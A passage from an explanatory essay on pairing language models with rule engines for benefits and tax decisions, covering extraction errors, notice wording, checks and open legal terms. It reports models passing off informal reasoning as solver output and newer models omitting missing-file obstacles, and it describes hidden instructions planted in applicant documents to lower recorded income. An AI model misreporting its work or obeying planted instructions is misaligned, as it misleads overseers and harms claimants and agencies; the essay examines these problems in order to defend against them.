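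Wang and colleagues prompted the models to classify each claim by running the Z3 solver. The models often reported "entailed" or "contradicted" when Z3, run on their formulas, returned "neutral". In these cases, the model had reasoned informally and presented its answer as though the solver had produced it, which Wang and colleagues call scope laundering. The rate ranged from 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Qwen's rate drops to 28.6% when cases with unusable formulas are excluded.

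A laundered answer can be correct, and Claude's higher score suggests that its informal reasoning often made up for gaps in its formulas. But readers will believe that a formal derivation supports the answer, and an agency defending the decision on appeal would find no trace to support it. The true rate may also be higher than these figures, which count only disagreements with Z3 and leave out cases where a model skips the solver but happens to give the same answer.

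The engine's own log is sufficient evidence of whether the model ran the solver, while the model's answer is not. The software can refuse to issue any decision that has no matching log entry.

### The model applies the rules and fixed code does the sums

Promise's agent reviews applications for help with heating and electricity bills. In *Inside the AI agent that gets benefits to people faster*, Rachapudi and Knospe explain that a language model reads the documents, interprets the context and applies the programme's rules. Fixed code adds up income and looks up the limits, so an arithmetic slip by the model cannot change whether a family qualifies. A person validates the straightforward cases and fully reviews the complex and borderline ones.

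This takes less work to build than a full rule engine, because nobody has to translate every eligibility rule into code, but it also guarantees much less. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) reproduces a San Diego hearing decision that shows where the difficulty can lie. A man living alone received food assistance under CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. He earned $336 every two weeks, which the county converted to $728.11 a month, and received another $1,950.30 a month in unemployment benefit. The ordinary monthly income limit for one person was $1,354, and some households qualified for a higher limit of $2,082. The man said someone had told him his unemployment benefit would not count as income. Under the rules it did count, which brought his monthly income to $2,678.41, over both limits.

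Suppose a model had handled this case and relied on what the man had heard. It would have passed only his wages to the calculator, which would have added them correctly and returned 728.11 dollars, a total under both limits. Similarly, a look-up tool returns whichever limit the model requests. A full rule engine would have the rule that unemployment benefit counts in its code, and would apply it as soon as the payment appeared in the fact record.

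Rachapudi and Knospe report that the agent handles a case in under two minutes, compared with five to ten for a human reviewer, and that it sped up approvals for nearly 14,000 applicants in its first month. They put its precision above 96%, compared with about 90% for human reviewers. They don't define precision, but it usually means the share of recommended approvals that were correct, which doesn't measure how many eligible families the agent failed to approve. They also say the agent applies the rules "the same way every time", but fixed arithmetic can't guarantee that when a language model interprets the rules.

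### The engine decides and the model writes the notice

Here the engine finishes before the model starts, so the model can't change the outcome, though it can still affect what the person believes the outcome is.

TurboTax uses Claude to explain refunds. In a 2025 talk, published as AI Engineer's *How Intuit uses LLMs to explain taxes to millions of taxpayers*, Intuit engineer Jaspreet Singh said that the tax engine supplies every number and the language models do no calculations. Tax experts write the prompts, which are filled in with the taxpayer's own figures. An audience member asked what would happen if the explanation gave 11,100 dollars when the true figure was 11,235. Singh replied that other machine-learning models check the text for invented numbers before the customer sees it, but he gave no detection rate. Anthropic's *Intuit helps millions of customers confidently file taxes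 with federal tax explainers* reports that customers rated these explanations as more helpful than earlier ones written without Claude. However, customers who need an explanation will find it hard to judge whether it is accurate.

Checking the numbers isn't enough. Suppose a household of three earns 630 dollars a week, or 2,730 a month, and the engine refuses it the food allowance. The trace shows size 3, limit 2,700, income 2,730, condition not met. The model writes:

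> Your household of three has a monthly income of 2,730 dollars. This is above the limit of 2,700 dollars, so you cannot receive the allowance this year.

Every number matches the trace, but "this year" has no basis in it. The test is monthly, so the family could qualify next month if their hours fall, but the letter has told them not to bother applying. A model could also add a reason that the engine never used, such as a missing payslip, and the family would then argue about the wrong issue in their appeal.

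### Templates or checked text

A fixed template avoids this. It might read "We refused your application because your monthly income of [income] is more than [limit], the limit for a household of [size]", with software copying the three values from the trace. A lawyer can approve the wording once, and every family with the same trace gets the same letter. But someone has to write a template for each reason in each language, and a letter with several reasons can be hard to read.

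Model-written text can suit the reader better, but it needs checking, and a wrong reply can pass a simple check. For example, one program in Handschuh and colleagues' catalogue accepts a reply only if it contains the engine's decision word, but they point out that "not admitted" would pass a check for "admitted".

One compromise is to let the model write the words around a gap and have software insert the value. Handschuh and colleagues report figures, which they did not rerun, from a hackathon project on emergency alerts. When a small model filled slots built by code, the official hazard term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 alerts, compared with 45% when the same model translated the alerts freely. Gaps protect only the values, so the model could still write "this year" in the wording between them.

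Another option is a read-back check. A second model sees only the finished letter and lists the facts it finds, and software compares them with the trace. Among 2,078 instructions in another hackathon project, this check cut the share with a changed meaning from 4.6% to 0.2%. It would catch "this year" only if the list had a field for how long the refusal lasts.

For a letter refusing benefits, the safest choice is to put the result, the reasons, the amounts and the right of appeal in a template. The model can answer questions about the letter separately. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring how a set of rules applies to a scenario, divides the work this way. It generates explanations from templates and shows users which text came from the model.

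### Checking a notice against the law

A notice can match the trace and still be unlawful if the engine's rule is wrong. In the published version of the 2025 framework mentioned earlier, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla check notices against the law itself. OpenAI's o1 model translated CalFresh regulations into logical rules, each with a citation, and then translated the reason given in a county's notice into the same form. A solver tests whether the rules, the reason, the facts and the outcome can all be true at once. If they can't, it returns a small set of conflicting rules.

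The test used 50 cases from published hearing decisions and a contradictory copy of each, made by reversing the outcome. The copy of the San Diego notice, for example, gave excessive income as the reason for approving benefits. The solver distinguished consistent cases from contradictory ones with 97.7% accuracy, and all its errors concerned student status. It was worse at identifying the right rule, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

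Reversing the outcome creates a much cruder error than most real notices would contain, so the test doesn't show whether the system would detect a wrong time limit or an invented extra reason.

The rule in the San Diego example is that income above the limit makes a household ineligible. This rule alone doesn't contradict the refusal of a household whose income is below the limit, since there could be another reason to refuse it. To catch a wrongful refusal of that household, the checker must also compare the notice's claim that income is too high with the actual figures, including the correct limit. The worked example uses 2,082 dollars, while the hearing decision gives 1,354 dollars as the ordinary limit. The man's income was above both, so the result was the same, but it would have been different for someone earning 1,700 dollars.

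## What happens when the model gives the engine a wrong fact?

The engine treats every value the model enters in the fact record as true, so a small misreading near a limit can reverse the outcome. Suppose the household of three submits a blurred photograph of a payslip, and the model reads 620 dollars a week as 626. The engine converts this into 2,712.67 dollars a month, which is over the 2,700 limit, and refuses a family that should get the food allowance.

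The trace will show no error, because it proves only that the engine followed the rules. It may even make an official more confident in the refusal, since it looks like proof that someone has verified the decision. To find the mistake, someone has to check the payslip against the fact the model supplied.

### How a wrong field becomes a wrong decision

An error this small changes eligibility only for families near the limit. The amount of tax owed, however, depends on income at every level, so at a tax rate of 20%, overstating someone's pay by 6 dollars a week adds 62.40 dollars to the year's bill.

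A real fact record has many fields, so small error rates add up. Suppose a record has 12 fields, the model gets each one right 99.5% of the time, and errors are independent. The chance that all 12 are right is 0.995¹², or about 94.2%, so about 5.8% of records contain at least one wrong field. An agency with 100,000 applications a year would have about 5,800 such records. Raising the accuracy of each field to 99.9% would cut the share to 1.2%.

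How many of these files end in a wrong decision depends on how many cases lie near a limit. Take 10,000 households of three and look only at weekly pay, which the model misreads in 50 files. Suppose every misreading is 6 dollars too high or 6 dollars too low, with equal probability, which moves monthly income by 26 dollars. A reading that is too high causes a wrongful refusal only if the true income is less than 26 dollars below the limit. One that is too low causes a wrongful award only if the true income is no more than 26 dollars above it. If 1% of households fall in each of these bands, the agency can expect half a wrong decision per 10,000 files. If 10% do, perhaps because people limit their hours to keep the allowance, it can expect five. For small errors like these, the general rule is:

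> share of wrong decisions ≈ error rate × size of the error in dollars × share of cases per dollar of income near the limit

With 1% of households in each band, that is 0.005 × 26 × (0.01 ÷ 26) = 0.00005. A vendor can supply the first two numbers, but the third comes from the agency's own past cases, and the agency can calculate it before buying anything.

The rule does not hold for large errors. If the model mistakes weekly pay for fortnightly pay, it halves the household's income. A family of three on 1,000 dollars a week has a monthly income of 4,333.33 dollars, but the engine would receive 2,166.67 and award the allowance. This mistake would wrongly admit any household of three with a true monthly income between 2,700 and 5,400 dollars, and most such households have incomes far above the limit.

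### How accurately models read documents

In *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested extraction on 39 real payslips in English, Indonesian and Chinese from customers of OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Software straightened and cleaned each scan, transcribed the text and picked out the relevant pages. A small open model then extracted the values.

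*VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) used documents closer to tax forms. Software filled 1,777 one-page US government forms with invented values, so all the text was cleanly typed, with no handwriting. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), who work for the insurer John Hancock, tested models on 1,000 insurance application forms, none of them from real customers.

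| Documents | Fields per document | Model | Fields right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payslips | 5 | MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 96.9% |
| Government forms | 11 (median) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% |
| Government forms | 11 (median) | GPT-4o | 94.8% |
| Insurance applications | 36 | GPT-4.1 | 76.8% |
| Insurance applications | 36 | Qwen2.5-VL, trained on 4,000 similar forms | 92.7% |

In the payslip result, six of 195 fields were wrong. Without the preparatory steps, the same model got 88.7% of the fields right. The five fields tested were net pay, commission, currency, month and year. The test didn't include the pay period, and misreading that can double or halve an applicant's calculated income. OCBC's staff must check every value before anyone uses it, because regulation requires a manual review.

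GPT-4.1's low score on the insurance forms came mostly from nine tick-box fields, where it was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. It scored about 93% on typed text fields. A small model that Patel and colleagues had trained on such forms got 99% of the tick boxes right. Barzelay and colleagues left tick boxes out of their test because their software couldn't draw them reliably. This omission is significant for benefits processing, where a single box may record whether the applicant has another job.

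The best result in the table is lower when accuracy is measured by whole forms instead of single fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro got every field right on 82.8% of the government forms, and GPT-4o on 64.3%. Barzelay and colleagues estimate that about 1.5% of their answer key is wrong, so the best models are probably a little more accurate than these figures. Newer models would probably do better. But benefits offices rarely receive such clean documents. When the researchers reduced the image resolution from 200 dots per inch to 50, Gemini 2.5 Pro still got 96.3% of fields right, but GPT-4o fell to 65.7%.

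Medical notes are harder because the facts are scattered through prose. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, 83.8% of the values a model extracted from radiation oncology notes matched the clinic's routinely recorded data. But a manual review found that about 7.5% of the clinic's values were wrong, so some of the mismatches may have been human errors. An agency can judge a model more fairly if it also measures its clerks' accuracy.

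### Errors that come in groups

The 5.8% figure assumes that errors are independent, but the results on the government forms suggest that they aren't. GPT-4o got 64.3% of those forms entirely right. The forms averaged about 12 fields, and if its errors had fallen on fields at random, it would have got about 53% of 12-field forms entirely right. Part of the difference is because the forms vary in length, but errors probably also tend to fall on the same forms.

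*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark of business documents, shows how one error can make several fields wrong. On a typewritten Texas oil-field form, the model Gemma 4 26B left one field in a column empty and shifted that field's figure and the next three down one line, which made five fields wrong. It entered the form's total as 11,510 instead of 60,922, and the amount of oil skimmed as 60,922 instead of 17.

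Errors affect fewer applicants when they occur in the same files. At 99.5% accuracy, 10,000 files with 12 fields each contain about 600 wrong fields. If the errors are independent, they affect about 584 files. If all 12 fields in a file tend to be wrong together, the errors may affect only 50 files, and those files will be easier to spot.

Errors that recur across similar applicants are worse. Patel and colleagues trained a small model on nearly 3,000 artificial bank cheques, all dated 2024, and then gave it 400 Indian-style cheques. The model returned the date 06/05/2024 for every one of them. The date is valid, so nobody looking at a single cheque record would have reason to doubt it.

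In the food allowance, all 50 misread payslips might come from one cleaning company with an unusual payslip layout. If its workers live in households of three and earn about 620 dollars a week, the agency could wrongly refuse all 50, where the earlier calculation predicted half a wrong decision. A random check of 200 of the 10,000 files would have a 36% chance of missing all 50. The agency would do better to sample separately from each common payslip layout, language and type of image. Once it finds the fault, it can reopen every case with that layout.

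### Missing evidence

The fact record can also be wrong because a document never arrived. Suppose the mother in the household of three has a second job that pays 150 dollars a week, and the payslip for it fails to upload. The family's true income is 3,336.67 dollars a month, but the engine receives a figure of 2,686.67 and awards the allowance. If the missing page had instead listed the youngest child, the engine would apply the limit for two people, 2,150 dollars, and refuse a family that qualifies. In both cases, the trace looks the same as it would for a complete file.

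Models sometimes answer without flagging that information is missing. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI deleted the images that a set of questions referred to. OpenAI's o3 model, from 2025, still answered 86.7% of the time.

Newer models are not necessarily better at reporting gaps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the company's summary that the models were level with GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. An agency that upgrades to a model that reads better could therefore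 get one that reports gaps less reliably, so it should test for both.

The system shouldn't rely on the model to notice a missing document. Ordinary software can count the files and pages that arrived, confirm that the model received each one, and compare them with what the application requires. If the applicant says she has two jobs and only one payslip has arrived, the software can request the other before the engine runs, though it will still miss a job that nobody mentioned.

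### Typed fields and source pointers

Typed fields stop the crudest errors. A field for weekly pay will reject "about six hundred", and a date field will reject 31 February. In a different benchmark also called *ExtractBench* (2026), six models made 210 attempts to extract data from 35 documents, and only 107 produced output in a valid format. A format check would have stopped the rest. But only 72.9% of the values in the valid outputs were right, and a format check would accept 626 in place of 620.

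Each field also needs an explicit "unknown" value. Without one, a zero under "other income" can mean that the applicant has no other income or that the model found no document about it. An engine that handles both cases the same way repeats the error of the British Nationality Act program, which treated a failure to identify a baby's parents as proof that neither parent qualified.

A model that is allowed to answer "unknown" may still not do so. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) tested models on handwritten forms with some empty fields. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised 93% of the empty fields and had a 7% rate of invented values.

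The engine can often work out whether an unknown value matters. If the last digit of the weekly pay is illegible and the first two are 62, the pay is at least 620 dollars and less than 630. The family of three then has a monthly income between 2,686.67 and 2,730 dollars, a range that includes the limit, so someone has to ask for a better copy. If the first two digits are 30, the family qualifies whatever the last one is, and the engine can decide the case at once.

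Another defence is to store each value with a pointer to its place in the source document. A value with no source is suspect, so this check exposes many values that the model invented. Pointers also save reviewers time, because they can look at one line instead of searching the whole file. The pointer should lead to the image of the payslip, not to transcribed text, because a reviewer who compares an incorrect 626 with a transcription containing the same error won't notice the mistake.

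Software can check that a value appears in the document, but this doesn't show that the model put it in the right field. All the misplaced figures on the oil-field form were on the page. A model that mistakes the year's total pay for the week's pay can also point to a number in the document. Checking pointers won't reveal a missing payslip, because there is nothing to point to.

### Totals and outside records

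Range checks catch implausible values, such as weekly pay of 6,200 dollars for a part-time cleaner. A flagged value should lead to a question rather than a refusal, since some unusual values are true. Range checks can't catch an incorrect figure of 626 dollars, because that is a plausible weekly wage.

A consistency check can catch a wrong fact. Suppose a payslip shows gross pay of 620 dollars, deductions of 70 and net pay of 550. If the model reads the gross pay as 626, the figures no longer add up, and the software can flag the file. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to government accounts, where the figures in a column must add up to the printed total. On the oil-field form, the two water volumes that make up the total were 49,412 and 11,510. Gemma gave the total as 11,510, which is smaller than the first volume alone, so addition would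 have exposed the error.

Consistency checks miss errors that don't affect the arithmetic. If the model copies every amount correctly from a fortnightly payslip but records the pay period as weekly, gross pay minus deductions will still equal net pay. The checks will also pass a payslip that belongs to someone else, or a forged one whose figures add up.

Payroll records or a population register are more useful because they don't depend on the submitted document. They can reveal a misread wage, a forged payslip, a second job or a missing child. But they often lag behind events and leave out cash work, and the software may match an applicant to another person with the same name. They also contain mistakes, as the oncology clinic's records did, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the model was wrong.

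Since wages vary, an agency will usually allow some difference between the payslip and the payroll record. A 5% tolerance on 620 dollars is 31 dollars, so the agency would accept 626. Running the engine on both figures to see whether the outcome changes is a better test. If the payroll record shows 620 and the model extracts 626, the family qualifies on the first figure but not the second, and someone should look at the payslip. If the figures are 300 and 330, the family qualifies either way. When the decision is about an amount rather than a yes or no, the agency can set a dollar limit on how far the two results may differ.

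### A second reading

Comparing two separate readings of the same document can catch random slips. If each reading gets the weekly pay wrong in 0.5% of files and the errors are independent, both will be wrong in only one file in 40,000. The readings will disagree in about 1% of files, which is a manageable number to check.

Two models often make the same mistake. If two-fifths of each model's errors come from smudges that both misread in the same way, they will agree on a wrong value in 0.2% of files, or one in 500. That is 80 times the rate calculated for independent errors.

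Shared errors appear to be common. GPT-5 got 24 of Jurayj and colleagues' 100 tax cases wrong in a single attempt, and two attempts agreed on a wrong answer in nine cases. If the errors had been independent, both attempts would have been wrong in only about six cases, and they would seldom have given the same amount. Using different software to read the page may not help enough either. Patel and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on images of cheques and on text that a separate program had transcribed from them. With both inputs, the model tended to return other numbers that looked like dates along with the real date.

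Models from different companies might share fewer errors. In *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026) combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to extract data from 30 reports on patients with multiple sclerosis. An agency considering this approach should count how often the models agree on a wrong value in its own documents, because that rate can't be calculated from their separate accuracy scores. Combining models also won't make up for a missing payslip, since every model will read the same incomplete file.

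### Asking the applicant

The applicant can correct errors that no other check would find. A mother knows how many children live with her, and she may notice that the agency has recorded only one of her jobs. The software should show her the facts in plain words, beside the part of the document they came from, before the engine makes a binding decision. "You earn 626 dollars a week before tax" is much easier to correct than a notice that her income is too high.

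People may still click "confirm" without reading closely, especially on a long form or in a second language. Caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study accepted wrong suggestions even on easy questions, and applicants may do the same with a prefilled form. For the few fields that could change the outcome, the software could ask the applicant to type the value before showing the model's reading. This takes longer, but it keeps the applicant's answer independent of the model's.

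Applicants also have little reason to correct errors in their favour, and some will lie. Payroll data is a better defence against both problems. If an agency later finds that it overpaid an applicant because a model misread something, it shouldn't treat her click on "confirm" as proof that she misled the agency.

Together, these defences catch many errors that any one of them would miss. Checking the sum on the payslip catches the misread 626, while payroll data or the applicant can reveal the second job. The checks don't settle how much doubt should send a case to an official, and they won't find an error in the engine's rules.

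### Instructions hidden in documents

Someone may submit a document with text meant for the model, such as an instruction to record a lower income. A narrow fact record limits the damage because it has no field for an instruction to approve the claim, and nothing in the document can change the limit of 2,700 dollars. The agency can reduce the damage further by preventing the model that reads documents from doing anything else, such as sending messages or opening other people's files. It should also avoid a free-text "notes" field that another model reads later, since that model could then read the instruction too.

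A hidden instruction in an applicant's documents can still make the model enter 500 as weekly pay when the true figure is 700. The engine would then award the allowance, and its trace would show no error. Linking the figure to its source helps if the payslip visibly says 700, and payroll data helps even if it doesn't. A second model may follow the same hidden instruction, and asking the applicant to confirm the figure gives no protection if the applicant planted the instruction. Agencies face much the same problem with forged payslips, which need no hidden instructions, so the most useful defence is a source of income data that the applicant can't edit.

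## Who should settle the terms that rules leave open?

Suppose the document checks have worked and every figure in the fact record is right. A mother lives with her son and a lodger. The lodger is out of work, has his own room and eats with them most evenings. Their only income is the mother's 620 dollars a week, or 2,686.67 dollars a month. If the lodger counts as part of the household, the monthly limit is 2,700 dollars and the family qualifies by 13.33 dollars. If he doesn't, the limit is 2,150 dollars and the family is 536.67 dollars over it.

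The engine can't proceed until it has a yes or no about the lodger. It will still issue the binding decision, but whoever supplies that answer has in effect decided the case. A payslip misread by 6 dollars a week mattered only to families within 26 dollars of the limit, while the question about the lodger matters to any mother and son with a monthly income above 2,150 dollars and up to 2,700.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that a general word has a core of clear cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers a family car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. Better drafting can't remove all such doubt, because lawmakers don't foresee every case and haven't decided what they want in the ones they miss. Hart thought an official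 has to choose how to treat a doubtful case by asking whether it is enough like the clear ones in the ways that matter.

*Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on formally verified law, treats eligibility rules as suitable for computation and places the analysis of open-textured terms in Hart's penumbra, where it is unclear whether a term applies. The food allowance rule involves both, because calculating the limit is arithmetic but the household size depends on what "household" means.

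### Machina Pauliana, step by step

Boven and colleagues built their insolvency system around this problem. A director might, for example, sell the company car to himself months before the company goes bankrupt, and offset the price against a loan he claims to have made to it. An insolvency practitioner can undo the sale under Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act if it was voluntary, it harmed the creditors, and the debtor knew, or ought to have known, that it would. If the other party gave something in return, the same test of knowledge applies to that party.

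The researchers wrote these conditions by hand in Catala, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. They left voluntariness, harm and knowledge as yes/no inputs. A case then goes through four steps:

1. A model reads the facts and extracts two dates and three simpler yes/no values, such as whether the debtor carried out the transaction.
2. For each open term, software searches 846 Dutch judgments for similar cases in which the court ruled on that term. If another court also heard one of those cases, the software adds that court's decision, which may have overturned the first.
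3. The model reads the case, the law and the retrieved judgments, and answers with a yes or no and an explanation. Voluntariness and harm need one answer each. Knowledge needs eight, partly because the Act presumes it for some transactions in the year before bankruptcy and lets the parties rebut the presumption.
4. The Catala program combines the answers and the dates, and returns whether the practitioner can undo the transaction.

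The table shows the results on ten cases, with five retrieved judgments for each term. The three middle columns are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Voluntary | Harm to creditors | Knowledge | Correct verdicts out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 6 |

Someone tossing a coin would get at least seven of ten verdicts right about 17% of the time, so the totals are weak evidence. The cases were also harder than average, because most came from a journal that publishes legally noteworthy judgments. But the weakness on knowledge appeared in all three models, and providing precedents didn't fix it. Each model got the same number of verdicts right without retrieved judgments.

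In one case, all three models found no proof that the debtor knew of the harm, so the engine returned that the practitioner could not undo the transaction. The court reached the opposite conclusion, treating knowledge as established because nobody had adequately disputed it. The models could hardly have inferred this from the description they received. Mistral also wrongly applied the one-year presumption to a transaction in 2005 and a bankruptcy in 2009. The engine compared the dates and rejected the presumption, though the error stayed in Mistral's written explanation. The engine had a rule for dates but no way to check the models' answer on knowledge.

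### How steady are models' readings?

Larger studies have tested whether models give the same answer twice. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three models each of 500 legal questions 20 times, with identical wording and at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 gave both possible answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis; the answers differed in the weight given to the same arguments. The questions came from appeals on which the judges had split, so this inconsistency is roughly what one would expect in Hart's penumbra.

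Models are less consistent when a question is reworded than when it is repeated. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 scenarios about what an insurance policy covers, and worded the question for each scenario in nine ways, such as "is John covered", "is John not covered" and "do you disagree that John is covered". The models gave the same judgement under all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Most of the models were small, and some of the wordings would confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest model, was consistent across at least eight wordings in 68 of the 138 scenarios.

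The same study compared the models with more than 1,300 people. With the best-performing wording and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her.

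These are old models, and newer ones are much steadier. In a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, GPT-5 with reasoning switched on was fairly robust to rewording, although its answers still differed from people's.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a case that other researchers had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger suffers $750,000 in pain and other non-economic harm in a car accident, and the judge must choose between the law of Nebraska, which allows the full sum, and that of Kansas, which caps it at $250,000. Half the time the judge sits in Wyoming, where a rule selects the state in which the accident happened. The other half, the judge sits in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. For South Dakota, the experiment counted the state where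 both parties lived as the right answer. GPT-5 gave the right answer in all 200 runs, and the judges did so in 52% of cases.

Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has one right answer. Courts applying it must consider where the injury and the conduct took place and where the parties live. One judge reasonably chose Kansas because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment all took place there. GPT-5's perfect score under the standard may therefore show that it applied an open standard as if it were a fixed rule. The older GPT-4.1 was just as consistent but much less sensible, since it always followed the standard and never followed the Wyoming rule.

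Other studies also find that models agree with one another more than people do. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's but varied far less. Nearly all the models answered 24 hours to the landlord question. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), human examiners marking Thai bar exams split between two coherent readings where the marking rules gave no guidance, and none of the 26 models tested adopted the minority reading.

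For a benefits agency, this sameness has an advantage and a drawback. Suppose officials would count the lodger 70% of the time. Two identical families then have a 42% chance of getting different answers (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A model that always excludes him would treat the families alike and refuse both. But when officials disagree, a refused family can point to a neighbour who got the allowance, and a tribunal can settle the question for everyone. If one model answers every case the same way, there may be no conflicting decisions from which people could tell that the question was open.

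### Ask a person

The traditional answer is to leave open terms to an official, as the British Nationality Act program did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who think that code suits only prescriptive rules and that a person should decide wherever the law calls for judgement. Finnish law similarly restricts full automation where a decision needs case-by-case consideration.

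An official can go beyond the file by ringing the mother to ask who buys the food and whether the lodger would be expected to contribute if he found work. The Dutch court that treated knowledge as established had the parties in front of it and could see what they had failed to dispute. An official also has to answer for her choice to a manager and perhaps to a tribunal.

The objection is that people are slow, expensive and inconsistent. If experienced judges with 50 minutes and a full set of papers reach the expected answer about half the time, a caseworker with a long queue may not do better. Some of the judges' departures were probably errors, such as mistaking where the plaintiff lived. Others seem to reflect a dislike of the cap, which judges applied in 31% of cases, although the experimenters' reading of the law called for it in 46%. Whether that is a fault depends on whether officials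 should soften harsh rules. Posner and Saran take seriously the argument that a legal system benefits when they do, but that is little help to a family refused by a strict official when a lenient one would have approved them.

Showing the official a model's suggestion first might make her more consistent, but it could also replace her judgement, as it did for some of the caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study. If the agency wants a human judgement, it should collect the official's answer before showing her the model's.

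### Let the model answer and cite precedents

A model can answer in seconds at any hour and give reasons every time. If it cites earlier decisions, a claimant's adviser can look them up. Boven and colleagues found some good examples, including a case in which GPT-5.5 cited a 2007 judgment that the court itself had called "somewhat comparable".

Critics object that the arrangement hides a judgement inside a mechanical result. The trace will show "lodger counts: no, size 2, limit 2,150, income 2,686.67, condition not met". The first entry is a judgement, but it looks just like the other four, which are facts or arithmetic. The mother may conclude that she earns too much and never learn that the decision not to count the lodger was open to dispute.

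Defenders reply that human caseworkers make the same judgement less consistently, and often leave no better record of it. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) adds that a model's uncertainty can be measured, most usefully by how often its final verdict changes, so users can decide when to be sceptical. An agency could cheaply put the lodger's case to a model 20 times in varied wordings, which it can't do with an official. If the answer changes, the case is probably doubtful, but it may still be doubtful if the answer stays the same. For example, GPT-5 chose the state where both parties lived in all 100 runs under South Dakota's standard, even though that standard is debatable.

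The reply is fair on consistency, but it doesn't address the complaint about concealment, which applies equally to an official who ticks a box. The remedy in both cases is to record, along with the yes or no, who or what gave the answer, the reasons, the evidence, and what the outcome would have been if the answer had been different. The agency can then tell the mother in its notice that it did not count her lodger and would have awarded the allowance if it had.

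Precedents are a weaker safeguard than they appear, because even a genuine and relevant citation doesn't settle the matter. In the same case in which GPT-5.5 cited the 2007 judgment, it and Gemini both cited a 2014 judgment but reached opposite conclusions about whether a payment had harmed creditors. Gemini applied the judgment by analogy, while GPT-5.5 distinguished it and agreed with the court. Lawyers often disagree in the same way, so this isn't a malfunction.

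A model's citation may also have little to do with its answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) found that models name authorities more readily than they depend on them to reach conclusions. By contrast, *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that legal models trusted false material because it looked authoritative, and that larger models did so more. Readers also cannot tell whether an answer is right from the quality of its argument. In a small study of human rights cases, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found almost no relationship between the quality of a model's reasoning and whether it had predicted the court's decision. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein conclude more generally in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that models can produce persuasive, law-like prose without the legal reasoning that is supposed to justify it.

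A rule engine can partly check arguments about open-textured terms. *Closing the Loop* suggests verifying the structure of such an argument, for instance that it addresses every factor the law requires. Software could reject an answer about the lodger that never mentions shared meals, but it couldn't determine whether an answer gave shared meals the right weight.

### Write narrower rules for typical cases

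The agency could instead decide in advance which lodgers count as part of the household. For example, it might count a lodger who has lived there for three months and shares the main meal at least five days a week. The engine then needs two numbers, which the applicant can supply and dispute, and no one has to interpret "household" in ordinary cases.

Defining a term in detail in advance means that people argue about it once, in public, before anyone knows which families will gain. Everyone in the same position then gets the same answer. Human decision-makers also seem to follow rules more closely than standards. The federal judges were about 32 percentage points more likely to follow the law under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, though some of that gap may just be judges using the latitude the standard gave them. Insurers take this approach when they write detailed criteria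 for "medically necessary" treatment.

The new rule can exclude people its drafters didn't have in mind. A lodger who works nights and eats with the family four days a week fails the test, even if he has lived with them for ten years. The rule also leaves a term open, since someone will have to decide what counts as a "main meal". And if "household" comes from a statute, the agency may have no power to narrow it. Applying the rule without exceptions could then exclude families whom the statute covers.

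A presumption avoids the worst of this problem, and the Dutch Act already contains one. Proving what a debtor knew is hard, so the law presumes knowledge for certain transactions in the last year before bankruptcy and lets the parties rebut it. The engine can check the dates and the type of transaction, and someone has to judge what the debtor knew only if a party offers a rebuttal. The meals rule could work the same way, and the night worker's family could ask an official for an exception.

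For the food allowance, this is probably the best starting point. Before using it, the engine should run the case both ways, as it would for an illegible digit on a payslip. If the mother earned 300 dollars a week and the lodger still had no income, the family would qualify either way, and nobody would need to settle his status for this decision. The presumption can settle most of the remaining cases, and officials can decide the exceptions.

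### Let the model answer only in the applicant's favour

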